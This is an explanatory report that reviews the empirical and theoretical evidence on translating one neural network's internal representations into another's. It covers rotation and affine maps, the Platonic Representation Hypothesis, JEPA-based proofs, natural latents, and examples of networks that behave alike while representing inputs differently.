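# Can one neural network's representations be translated into another's? The empirical evidence

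## What it means to translate one network's representations into another's

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of calculations. The numbers it computes along the way, called representations, depend on what it learned in training. Two networks trained separately on the same data usually produce different numbers for the same photograph, even when they give the same answer. Research on translating representations asks whether a fixed rule can convert one network's numbers into another's, and how much of their meaning the conversion preserves. This matters because some researchers hope to oversee AI systems by reading their representations, and a tool made to read one network is of little use on another if the representations can't be translated.

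*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as a chain of functions, called layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs another. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so any two vectors of the same length have a distance between them and an angle measured from the origin. The vector that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer.

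A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at every layer. An embedding is a single vector that a model outputs for a whole text, word or image, often so that a search engine can find items with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

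### Why two training runs give different coordinates

Training begins from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside each layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the random draw of starting weights favours no direction, a training run is exactly as likely as the same run with a fixed rotation applied to a layer's vectors. A rotation here is any linear map that keeps all distances and angles, including reflections. Training therefore does not favour one orientation over another. Stretching the space along one axis, however, changes which patterns the network learns first, so the proportions of the space are not arbitrary in the same way.

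One can also rotate a trained network's internal coordinates without changing its output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models on low-precision numbers, relies on this. It multiplies the weights that write into the vectors between layers by a rotation, and the weights that read from them by its inverse, so the two cancel. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rotation made the model slightly worse on average, but the effect was tiny compared with the ordinary differences between models trained from different random starts.

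They also found that in a typical layer of their trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. A random orientation would have spread those values across all the coordinates. They suspect the main cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Training therefore follows the symmetry only roughly, even though the symmetry is nearly exact for the trained network.

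### Cat, dog, wolf and car

Suppose network A gives four inputs the two-number representations below, and consider two possible versions of network B.

| Input | Network A | B as A turned by 90 degrees | B as A's first coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| wolf | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 |

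In the turned version, the distances between inputs are the same in both networks. Dog lies 1.2 from wolf, cat lies about 0.63 from dog, and every other distance matches too. The rule "(x, y) becomes (−y, x)" recovers all of B from A. But the cosine between A's vector and B's vector is 0 for each of the four inputs, so a comparison of matched vectors would suggest that the networks have nothing in common.

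In practice we don't know the rule beforehand and have to fit it to paired data, meaning inputs whose representations are known in both networks. The standard tool is the Procrustes fit, which *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) credits to Schönemann (1966) and Gower (1975). With A's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and B's as the rows of Y, the fit finds the rotation R that brings XR closest to Y in total squared distance. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed-form solution. The singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation (USVᵀ), and dropping the stretches leaves R = UVᵀ. For the four inputs above, XᵀY has the rows (0, 3.28) and (−0.72, 0). Dropping the stretches, 3.28 and 0.72, leaves the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the quarter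 turn. Fitting on cat and dog alone would have given the same matrix, which would also have mapped wolf and car correctly.

Translation between real networks can work surprisingly well. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on one image network's vectors and tested them on another's. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifiers averaged 95% accuracy on vectors from the original network, 16% on the other network's vectors without translation, and 93% after translation with a Procrustes fit.

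McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how much the orientations differ across nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 numbers in each hidden state. The fitted rotations were almost exactly as far from no rotation as random ones would be, scoring 31.99 on a measure where chance gives 32.00. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks representations into many features, few of them active at once, on one of the copies. At most layers, it reconstructed another copy's hidden states worse than always guessing their average. After a Procrustes fit, it accounted for 85 to 99% of their variance. These figures overstate the recovery. In McCann's smaller test network, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98% on the same measure. In Pythia, the features still responded to rather different inputs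 after the rotation, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44 depending on the layer.

### The families of map

A rotation is the most rigid translation map in common use. A rotation with scale also multiplies all distances by the same factor, which leaves angles and nearest neighbours unchanged. An affine map multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant vector, so it can stretch and shear. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that an invertible affine map keeps lines straight and planes flat but does not generally preserve angles or lengths. A small trained network can also bend lines. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) applies a similar series of increasingly flexible maps within a single model to find how flexible a map must be to account for the effect of a prompt change on the hidden states.

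Which of these maps counts as a mere change of coordinates depends on what uses the vector next. The experiments in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) multiplied a network's vectors by an invertible matrix and built the inverse into the final classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but cosines changed and inputs had different nearest neighbours. Fewer maps are harmless between the layers of a transformer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that each layer first normalises the vector it receives by dividing out its length. Stretching one axis changes that length by an amount that depends on the vector's direction, and no fixed matrix later in the network can undo this. Only a rotation combined with uniform scaling is harmless. This result applies within a single network, so whether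 two separately trained networks differ only by a rotation has to be measured.

The choice of family also affects how probes and steering vectors translate. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a representation, and a steering vector is a direction added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues stress that they translate by different rules. If a matrix M translates the representations, it also translates steering vectors, but translating a probe requires the inverse transpose of M. For example, if M stretches A's second coordinate tenfold, the step from wolf to dog grows from (0, 1.2) to (0, 12), while a probe's weight on that coordinate must fall from 1 to 0.1 to give the same reading. If M is a rotation, its inverse transpose is M itself, so the same matrix translates both.

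### Why a freer map proves less when it succeeds

An affine map can send any three of the four points in the example to any three positions, even ones that put cat next to car and far from dog. It can therefore fit three inputs perfectly whatever network B's representations are, so only the fourth input tests the translation. A rotation is more constrained because it preserves all distances between points.

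The same arithmetic applies to layers with thousands of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a similarity score is unchanged by invertible linear maps, it is the same for all representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, provided the examples' vectors are linearly independent. The obvious remedy is to test a map on inputs that were not used to fit it, which usually works well for linear maps.

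A very flexible map may pass a test on held-out data even when the network has learned nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) mapped a network's hidden states to the variables of a simple algorithm rather than to a second network, but the same problem applies. The task was to complete a sentence about two people, Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something to someone. They ran a language model on one sentence, replaced part of its mapped hidden state with the corresponding part from another sentence, and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps succeeded every time on held-out sentences in models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the success must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to that success rate only in a fully trained model.

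Rigid maps can understate what two networks share, because a rotation can fail even when the information is there in stretched form. It is therefore sensible to fit more than one type of map and compare the results, as Murphy and Brostow did. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's hidden states that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps on 6,000 words between language models of different families, then used the maps to translate the directions for 300 other words and measured the side effects on related and unrelated words. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". At middle depth, the side effects of the rotated directions correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own directions. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs showed no positive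 correlation. The rotation therefore achieved 92% of the unrestricted map's correlation, which is stronger evidence of shared structure than the unrestricted map's score alone.

In the CIFAR10 test of Maiorca and colleagues, too, the extra freedom of an affine map made almost no difference. The affine map scored 92% and the rotation 93%. But the researchers had first given every coordinate the same spread, which is itself a form of stretching. When they normalised only the vectors' lengths, the rotation scored 91% and the affine map 93%.

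### Five things a translation may preserve

The second version of B in the table has only A's first coordinate. The map from A to B is exact, since it only drops the second number. But no map back, however flexible, can separate dog from wolf, because both are 0.8 in B. A least-squares fit can at best put both at (0.8, 0), halfway between their original positions. A translation can therefore be exact in one direction and lossy in the other. Whether the loss matters depends on the task. If the task is only to separate animals from cars, B loses nothing relevant, since the sign of its one number separates them. A translation may preserve any of the following without the rest.

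1. The arrangement of inputs: which ones lie close together and which far apart.
2. The task score: the share of answers that come out right after translation.
3. The answer input by input. Two networks that each label 90% of photographs correctly will disagree on a fifth of them if they err on different ones.
4. The cues, meaning the patterns in the input, such as colour or shape, that a network relies on for its answer. One network might tell wolves from dogs by the muzzle and another by snow in the background, and their answers will match for as long as every wolf in the photographs stands in snow.
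5. The effect when someone inserts the translated vector into the other network: whether it changes what that network does in the way the network's own vector would.

The fitting method affects which of these the map keeps. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted some maps to network B's vectors and others to B's final outputs. At several layers of their image networks, the map fitted to the vectors ruined accuracy, while the one fitted to the outputs kept most of it. But a map fitted to the outputs can score well without producing the vectors that B itself would have computed, so its score is poor evidence about the arrangement.

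Insertion is a more demanding check. Murphy and Brostow took the direction "elephant minus dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the image vectors of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The picture showed two dogs side by side. When they added the vector to the left half only, Qwen's answer described an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, such edits made Qwen name the new object in the chosen half 92% of the time, compared with 100% for Qwen's own vector and 0% for a shuffled rotation. This is direct evidence on the fifth item, but it doesn't show which cues either model uses to recognise an elephant.

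Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test. A similarity score, such as CKA (centred kernel alignment), is a single number that measures how similarly two networks arrange their representations of the same inputs, without fitting a map between them. Stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combined network performs. Embedding translation fits a map between two models' embeddings and checks whether the translated embedding of a text or image lands near the second model's own embedding of it. A hidden-state swap inserts a translated hidden state from one language model into another mid-run and records what the second model then generates.

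## The case that networks are converging on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This is a much bolder claim than that two networks trained on the same photographs arrange them in similar ways, which would not be very surprising. A photograph of a dog and a caption describing it both record the same event. On this view, a network that models either pictures or words well enough will end up modelling the same underlying events.

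Huh and colleagues call the supposed endpoint of learning the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows. Huh and colleagues claim that networks get closer to the platonic representation as they grow and learn to do more, but not that any network has reached it.

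### Measuring agreement between pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between the vectors for every pair of inputs. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.) In the animal example, the quarter turn doesn't change network A's kernel. The inner product of dog and wolf, for instance, is 0.28 before and after. They define alignment as the similarity of two kernels, so networks can converge without producing the same vectors, provided they arrange the inputs in the same way. With this definition, they can also compare a vision model with a language model. The vision model's kernel covers a set of photographs and the language model's covers the matching captions, so the two tables are the same size.

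Their main measure was neighbour overlap. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share of neighbours that appeared in both lists. With about 1,000 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Huh and colleagues also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score on it. Models that solved more tasks had more similar kernels, while weak models differed more from one another. But 60 of the 78 models belonged to one family of designs and were trained by a similar method on a wide range of datasets, many of them synthetic. Some of the variety among the weak models may therefore come from unusual training data rather than weakness itself.

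The second experiment compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the vision models from several. For each pair, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's hidden states over the caption, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the best match. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with captions, overlapped most, but its overlap fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models closer to DINOv2, a vision model that learns from photographs without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

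The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. That is far above chance but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference in what the models represent. The result also depends on the measure. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They attribute this to CKA giving weight to every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact distance may not matter. The trend became clearer as they narrowed the comparison to closer neighbours, so their evidence is mainly about which things lie near each other. Later work, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), has reopened the question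 of how these scores change with scale.

### Why larger and more general networks might agree

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. One comes from learning many tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The version of network B that kept only A's first coordinate could separate animals from cars, but its representation would not work for a network that must also separate dogs from wolves. A network trained on the whole internet has to meet a huge number of such requirements.

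Size is another reason networks might converge. If there is a best representation for a given training objective, a small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Large networks are more likely to be able to compute it. Huh and colleagues add that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and that this tendency grows with size. Without this tendency, a very large network might find a needlessly complicated solution that no other network shares.

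Adding tasks restricts what information a representation must contain, but not how it arranges that information. As we saw, stretching a space can change the nearest neighbours while leaving every prediction intact. Something other than the tasks, such as the simplicity pressure, therefore has to select one arrangement. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied this selection in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error have representations that do not match, but the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, leads to ones that do. If real networks resemble these, convergence depends on how people train them as well as on the world they learn about.

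### Two networks that learn the same table

The most precise part of the argument concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which can produce an image, a caption or some other observation.

1. Let P(a) be the frequency of observation a, and P(a, b) the probability that two observations made close together are a and b. The learner sees "positive" pairs, which follow P(a, b), and "negative" pairs, which combine two independent draws and so follow P(a)P(b).
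2. The best possible classifier scores a pair by the logarithm of the odds that it is positive. This works out as log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. If dogs and beaches each make up 10% of observations, and dog and beach make up 4% of nearby pairs instead of the 1% expected by chance, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If they met only as often as chance predicts, it would be 0.
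3. The network must produce each score as the inner product of two vectors. If it can do this exactly, its kernel is the table of PMI values plus a constant.
4. Suppose that every event leaves exactly one image, and every image comes from exactly one event. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their events do, so the PMI table for images is the PMI table for events. The same holds for captions. A network trained on images and another trained on captions therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

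In this ideal world, a rotation would translate one network's representations into the other's without error, once we subtract the average vector from each set. The subtraction removes the constant, so the two sets have identical inner products, and sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation (after we pad the shorter vectors with zeros).

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption in step 4. The caption "an animal in the snow" fits both the dog and the wolf, so a network that learns from such captions has one row in its table where the image network has two, and no map can separate them again. Real observations are also noisy, since ten people will describe one photograph in ten ways.

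The other steps have conditions too. Step 2 requires unlimited data and perfect training. For step 3, Huh and colleagues prove that the network can represent the table exactly in worlds where different events occur together no more often than chance, and all at nearly the same rate. The example of the dog on the beach doesn't meet this condition, which they call somewhat strict and expect others can relax. The whole derivation covers contrastive learners, but the language models in their experiment learned by predicting the next token.

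They do offer one test on real data. From 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in small photographs, they calculated how often colours occur together, turned the PMI values into distances, and used these to place the colours in three dimensions. They also placed 20 colour words in three dimensions, using the distances between the words in two language models. The layouts roughly matched human colour perception, with similar colours close together. Colour suits the argument unusually well, because colour words and patches of colour correspond almost one to one.

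Huh and colleagues present the PMI table as only one candidate for what networks converge on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on the endpoint.

### What Huh and colleagues concede

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" notes that convergence might fail because some information belongs to one modality. Words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper therefore suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two representations align only as far as their inputs' shared information and each network's capacity allow. It tests this by having a language model shorten detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Longer captions aligned better with the photographs, as the weaker version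 predicts.

They also note that robotics has shown no comparable convergence, and that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. They also concede that AI developers may be a cause of the convergence, since developers copy each other's designs, use the same hardware and often aim for systems that reason as people do. If that is why networks agree, the agreement may not continue when methods change.

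### A theorem about paired views

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) try to turn the hypothesis into a theorem and to explain why language models align so weakly with vision models. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as two views of the same thing. One term in its training objective brings the two vectors of each pair together, and a second stops the network from giving every input the same vector. In the version for which Balestriero and LeCun prove the result in full, the second term makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with mean zero and the same variance.

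The proof starts from the assumption that each image and each caption fully determines the state of the world it came from. The training objective then depends only on which states the pairs link, and how often. If the image pairs and the caption pairs link the same states equally often, both networks have the same objective, and any solution for one is a solution for the other. If that objective has only one solution apart from rotations, the two networks' representations can differ only by a rotation.

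Linear algebra determines whether there is only one solution. A suitably scaled matrix can record how often pairs link each state to each other state. A network whose vectors have n numbers does best by using this matrix's n leading eigenvectors, which are the patterns across states that paired inputs share most strongly. These are unique up to rotation if the nth eigenvalue is larger than the next.

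This makes the choice of pairs decisive. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair a good view if it is two separate observations of a scene, such as two people's captions for one photograph. The captions share the scene but not the wording, so a network gains nothing by recording the wording. A bad view is a pair of altered copies of one observation, such as one caption copied twice with different words hidden in each copy. These copies share the wording as well as the scene, and a network may use part of its vector to record the wording. Nothing in a photograph corresponds to that part, so no rotation can match it with an image network's vector.

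Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction resembles training on bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a document with the token that follows, and the two share an author and a style. Its best solution is also less constrained, since the output weights can compensate for any invertible linear map applied to the hidden states. Training therefore fixes the representation at best up to such a map, not up to a rotation. They present the link between next-token prediction and poor alignment as something to test, since their theorem about bad views doesn't strictly cover this case.

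### The experiments with good views

For the test, Balestriero and LeCun trained the same small text network in three ways on captions for 29,000 photographs. They then fitted a rotation between each trained network's vectors and DINOv2's, and measured how often it picked the right caption for a photograph from 1,000 candidates. The network trained on good views succeeded 24.6% of the time, against 13.3% with bad views and 11.8% with next-token prediction. Giving the next-token network two captions of the same photograph in sequence raised its score only to 13.7%, so the way training used the extra caption mattered, not just access to it. They also estimated how much of each network's representation the scene could explain, apart from the wording, and found 80% with good views, 66% with bad views and 61% with next-token prediction.

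An experiment with video clips supports the idea that networks' representations agree when their training methods treat the same pairs of inputs as equivalent. A vision model trained on different frames of a clip aligned better with text than one trained on crops of a single frame. DINOv2, which also learns from crops, was closer to the model trained on crops. Training on data from the same world was therefore not enough to make representations agree.

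The larger experiments trained on text attached to as many as 940 million web images and measured overlap on Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia benchmark. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters reached an overlap of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained by next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million samples, 42 times as many. Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token network earlier in training, so it may have reached that level sooner. Each JEPA sample also contained three texts, so the next-token network used 14 times as many tokens, not 42.

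After training on 900 million samples, the JEPA reached 0.184, above Qwen2.5-72B (0.154) and Llama-3-70B (0.151), which are more than 600 times its size. A run with a different training setting reached only 0.121, below both language models. More importantly, an image captioning system had written two of the three texts for each image. That system uses CLIP to process images, so information from CLIP's earlier training on paired images and text entered the JEPA's data. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those texts with the web page's own description and a paraphrase of it, the overlap in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This weakens the comparison with the large language models but not the comparison between training methods, which used identical texts, although the researchers tuned the settings only for good views.

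They also built an image captioner from parts that had never been trained together. They trained a decoder, using text alone, to reconstruct captions from the text JEPA's vectors. They then fitted a single linear map from the vectors of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 to the JEPA's, using 30,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. On COCO, a different collection of photographs, the captions scored 0.838 on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches that of human captions. Systems built on CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs, have scored about 0.91.

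The most useful result for the report's question comes from varying the map. These scores are for a version with a simpler decoder.

| Map fitted on Flickr pairs | CIDEr on Flickr | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Small non-linear network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map did slightly better than the rotation on the kind of photographs used to fit it, but much worse on new kinds. The rotation, which had less freedom to adapt to Flickr, still worked on the new kinds, as we would expect if the two spaces share much of their geometry. The match was still far from exact. The image vectors had more dimensions than the text vectors, so the "rotation" also had to discard some, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Even after the map, a photograph's vector and its caption's vector had an average cosine of only about 0.3. The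 captioner worked because Balestriero and LeCun had trained its decoder with enough noise to tolerate errors of that size.

### How much the theorem explains

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, found a gap between the theorem and the description of good views as two observations of one scene. In a small example, there are four equally common scenes: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. Each network can output only one number. The image network outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, while the text network outputs +1 for outdoors and −1 for indoors. Both networks give the same number to any two observations of one scene, so they have solved their training problem perfectly. But the two numbers are independent, so no rotation will align them.

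When pairs link each state only to itself, every pattern across the states is equally easy to preserve, so the gap between eigenvalues disappears and the solution is no longer unique. To force agreement, some pairs must link different but related states, such as the dog indoors and the dog outdoors, so that "dog" becomes the easier pattern to preserve. Balestriero and LeCun's formal definitions allow such pairs, but their caption experiments pair captions of the same image. The theorem also requires each caption to fully determine its scene, which captions don't do. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

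Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better views improve alignment, but denies that the theorem explains the results. That seems right, so something outside the proof must be making the networks favour the same patterns. One possible cause is that trimmed captions of similar scenes often look alike, which links those scenes indirectly. Another is that networks tend to give similar inputs similar vectors. Balestriero and LeCun themselves say that training on finite data depends on such tendencies.

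### Concepts that any good model must contain

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts a similar convergence without relying on assumptions about how a network learns. Its premise is that a concept summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. From this, Wentworth hypothesises that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

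In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are inferred rather than directly observed. Their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

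A latent is called natural if it meets two conditions with respect to two observations. The first is mediation, which means that once we know the latent, neither observation gives us any more information about the other. The second is redundancy, which means that we can work out the latent from either observation alone. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural for two well-separated portions of the gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one portion give us no more information about those in the other. The position of a single molecule is not natural, because we can't infer it from the other side of the container.

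The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Natural latents are enough because Bob's latent must contain any information the two observations share, or the observations would still be informative about each other once we knew his latent. Alice's latent can be worked out from either observation, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. The converse holds because Bob could use either observation as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

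This kind of argument is stronger than one from measured similarity because it covers every possible Bob who meets the assumptions. But those assumptions are demanding. In online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth notes that the guarantee can fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately, and warns that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". A network's hidden states may not satisfy mediation, and natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations.

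Another limitation is that the theorem requires each observation to determine the latent's value almost exactly, but real concepts are often noisy, so an observation gives only a probability for that value. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026) partly addresses this with a computer-checked proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most 1,771 times as large. Other contributors soon lowered the factor to 96. Even at that factor, an error of 0.01 bits in the noisy latent allows an error of nearly a full bit in the deterministic one, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Lorell expects the true factor to be close to 2.

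The theorem also shows only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. That function might be so complicated that every rotation and affine map a researcher tried would fail. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as part of their evidence that networks converge in practice, so here the measurements support the theory rather than the reverse.

### What this view predicts about translation

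If networks are converging, the map between two capable ones should be simple. Huh and colleagues expect it to be easy to find, perhaps even without paired data, a possibility that the section on embedding spaces examines. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem implies that, for vectors of n numbers, n well-chosen pairs determine the rotation. Real vectors match less exactly, so they need more pairs. When Balestriero and LeCun fitted the rotation for their small text network on 30,000 pairs instead of 1,000, accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 24.6% to 34.6%. For two language models trained by next-token prediction, their analysis suggests that the map may have to stretch the vectors as well as rotate them.

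If networks are converging on one representation, translations should get better as models become more capable, and a map fitted on one collection of inputs should work on others. Translation should mostly lose information that one of the networks never had, such as the camera angle for a text model. Broad distinctions should survive better than fine ones. In one of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, the correlation between matched image and text vectors was 0.70 along the direction in which the text vectors varied most, and about 0.1 by the 60th direction. Noise could produce the same pattern, but if the decline is real, a probe for a subtle property may not translate even where one for "dog" or "outdoors" does.

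The view also implies that a translation should preserve more than the task score. If two networks' vectors differed only by a rotation on every possible input, both networks would respond to the same cues, and a probe translated from one to the other would detect the same thing for the same reason. But the evidence comes from a limited set of inputs. Overlap measured on 1,024 Wikipedia images cannot show whether the cue for "wolf" is the muzzle or the snow unless some of the images contain one without the other.

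## The case that networks can behave alike and represent differently

The usual training objective depends only on a network's outputs. If many hidden representations lead to the same outputs, two networks can behave identically but have very different hidden representations. Anyone who expects the two networks to converge then has to explain why training should lead them to the same representation.

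### Many hidden layers for one output

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network. Its first layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden vector h = W₁x, and its second layer multiplies h by W₂ to give the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. But each hidden vector becomes Qh. If the columns of H are the original hidden vectors, the kernel changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH, and only a rotation or reflection is guaranteed to preserve it.

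In the animal example, if Q divides network A's second coordinate by ten and the next layer multiplies it by ten, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but dog's nearest neighbour changes from cat to wolf. Before the change, cat was 0.63 away and wolf 1.2. Afterwards, wolf is 0.12 away and cat 0.21.

This is a weak objection to translation, because Q itself translates one version into the other without loss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) raises a stronger objection by working out every pair of matrices that gives such a network the lowest possible training error. When the hidden layer has more dimensions than the task needs, it can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer ignores or cancels that information.

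Suppose a network has to tell dogs from wolves, and the amount of snow in the photograph doesn't matter. Its first layer could compute a number that separates dogs from wolves, add the amount of snow to it, and also store the amount of snow separately. The second layer could then subtract the snow. Snowy photographs would lie close together in the hidden layer, whichever animal they showed. Another network with identical outputs might not represent snow at all. A linear map converts the first network's hidden vectors into the second's exactly, but no map works in the other direction, because the second network's vectors don't include the amount of snow.

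Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights for a linear network that arranged its hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The network performed its task as well as any linear network could. They also adjusted the weights of a non-linear network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until its hidden vectors for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

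They also measured how well linear regression predicts one network's hidden vectors from another's, in effect fitting a linear translation map. The scores depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each network carried, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. A layer that carried a lot of it could predict the hidden layer of a network with a different function. A successful linear map is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

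Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour either, since two networks can share a hidden layer and use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports something like this in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations agreed most in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and the paper concludes that the similarity between trained models is left over from shared architecture and data statistics. The two scores don't establish this, because training could have erased the initial similarity and produced a different one.

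### Why training might still choose one

Ordinary training does not produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues had to look for theirs, so the existence of strange solutions is little evidence of how often they occur. The best reply to the argument so far is that something in training favours some solutions over others with the same output.

Braun and colleagues tested several requirements that might narrow down the hidden layer. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow it down, because the effect of that noise also depends on the size of the hidden vectors and the second layer's weights. In the stretched version of network A, the second layer multiplies a small number by ten, so it also multiplies any error in that number by ten. Large hidden vectors, in turn, amplify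 errors in the second layer's weights. For training inputs X and suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total squared size of the hidden vectors and the second layer's weights. Every solution that minimises this sum has the same kernel, which reflects the structure of the task.

The same holds for solutions with the smallest weights overall, although their kernel is different and also reflects the statistics of the inputs. So if the training method favours small weights, as many common ones do, the representations of two networks trained on the same data should match up to a rotation.

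In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang propose another mechanism for the convergence they proved in deep linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent takes finite steps based on small samples of data, which has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty on large gradients to the objective. Stretching a hidden layer makes the gradients smaller on one side and larger on the other. The penalty is lowest at a single balance between the two, which fixes the kernel up to scale. That balance doesn't depend on how the inputs are encoded, so two networks that receive the same data in different linear encodings still end up with matching representations.

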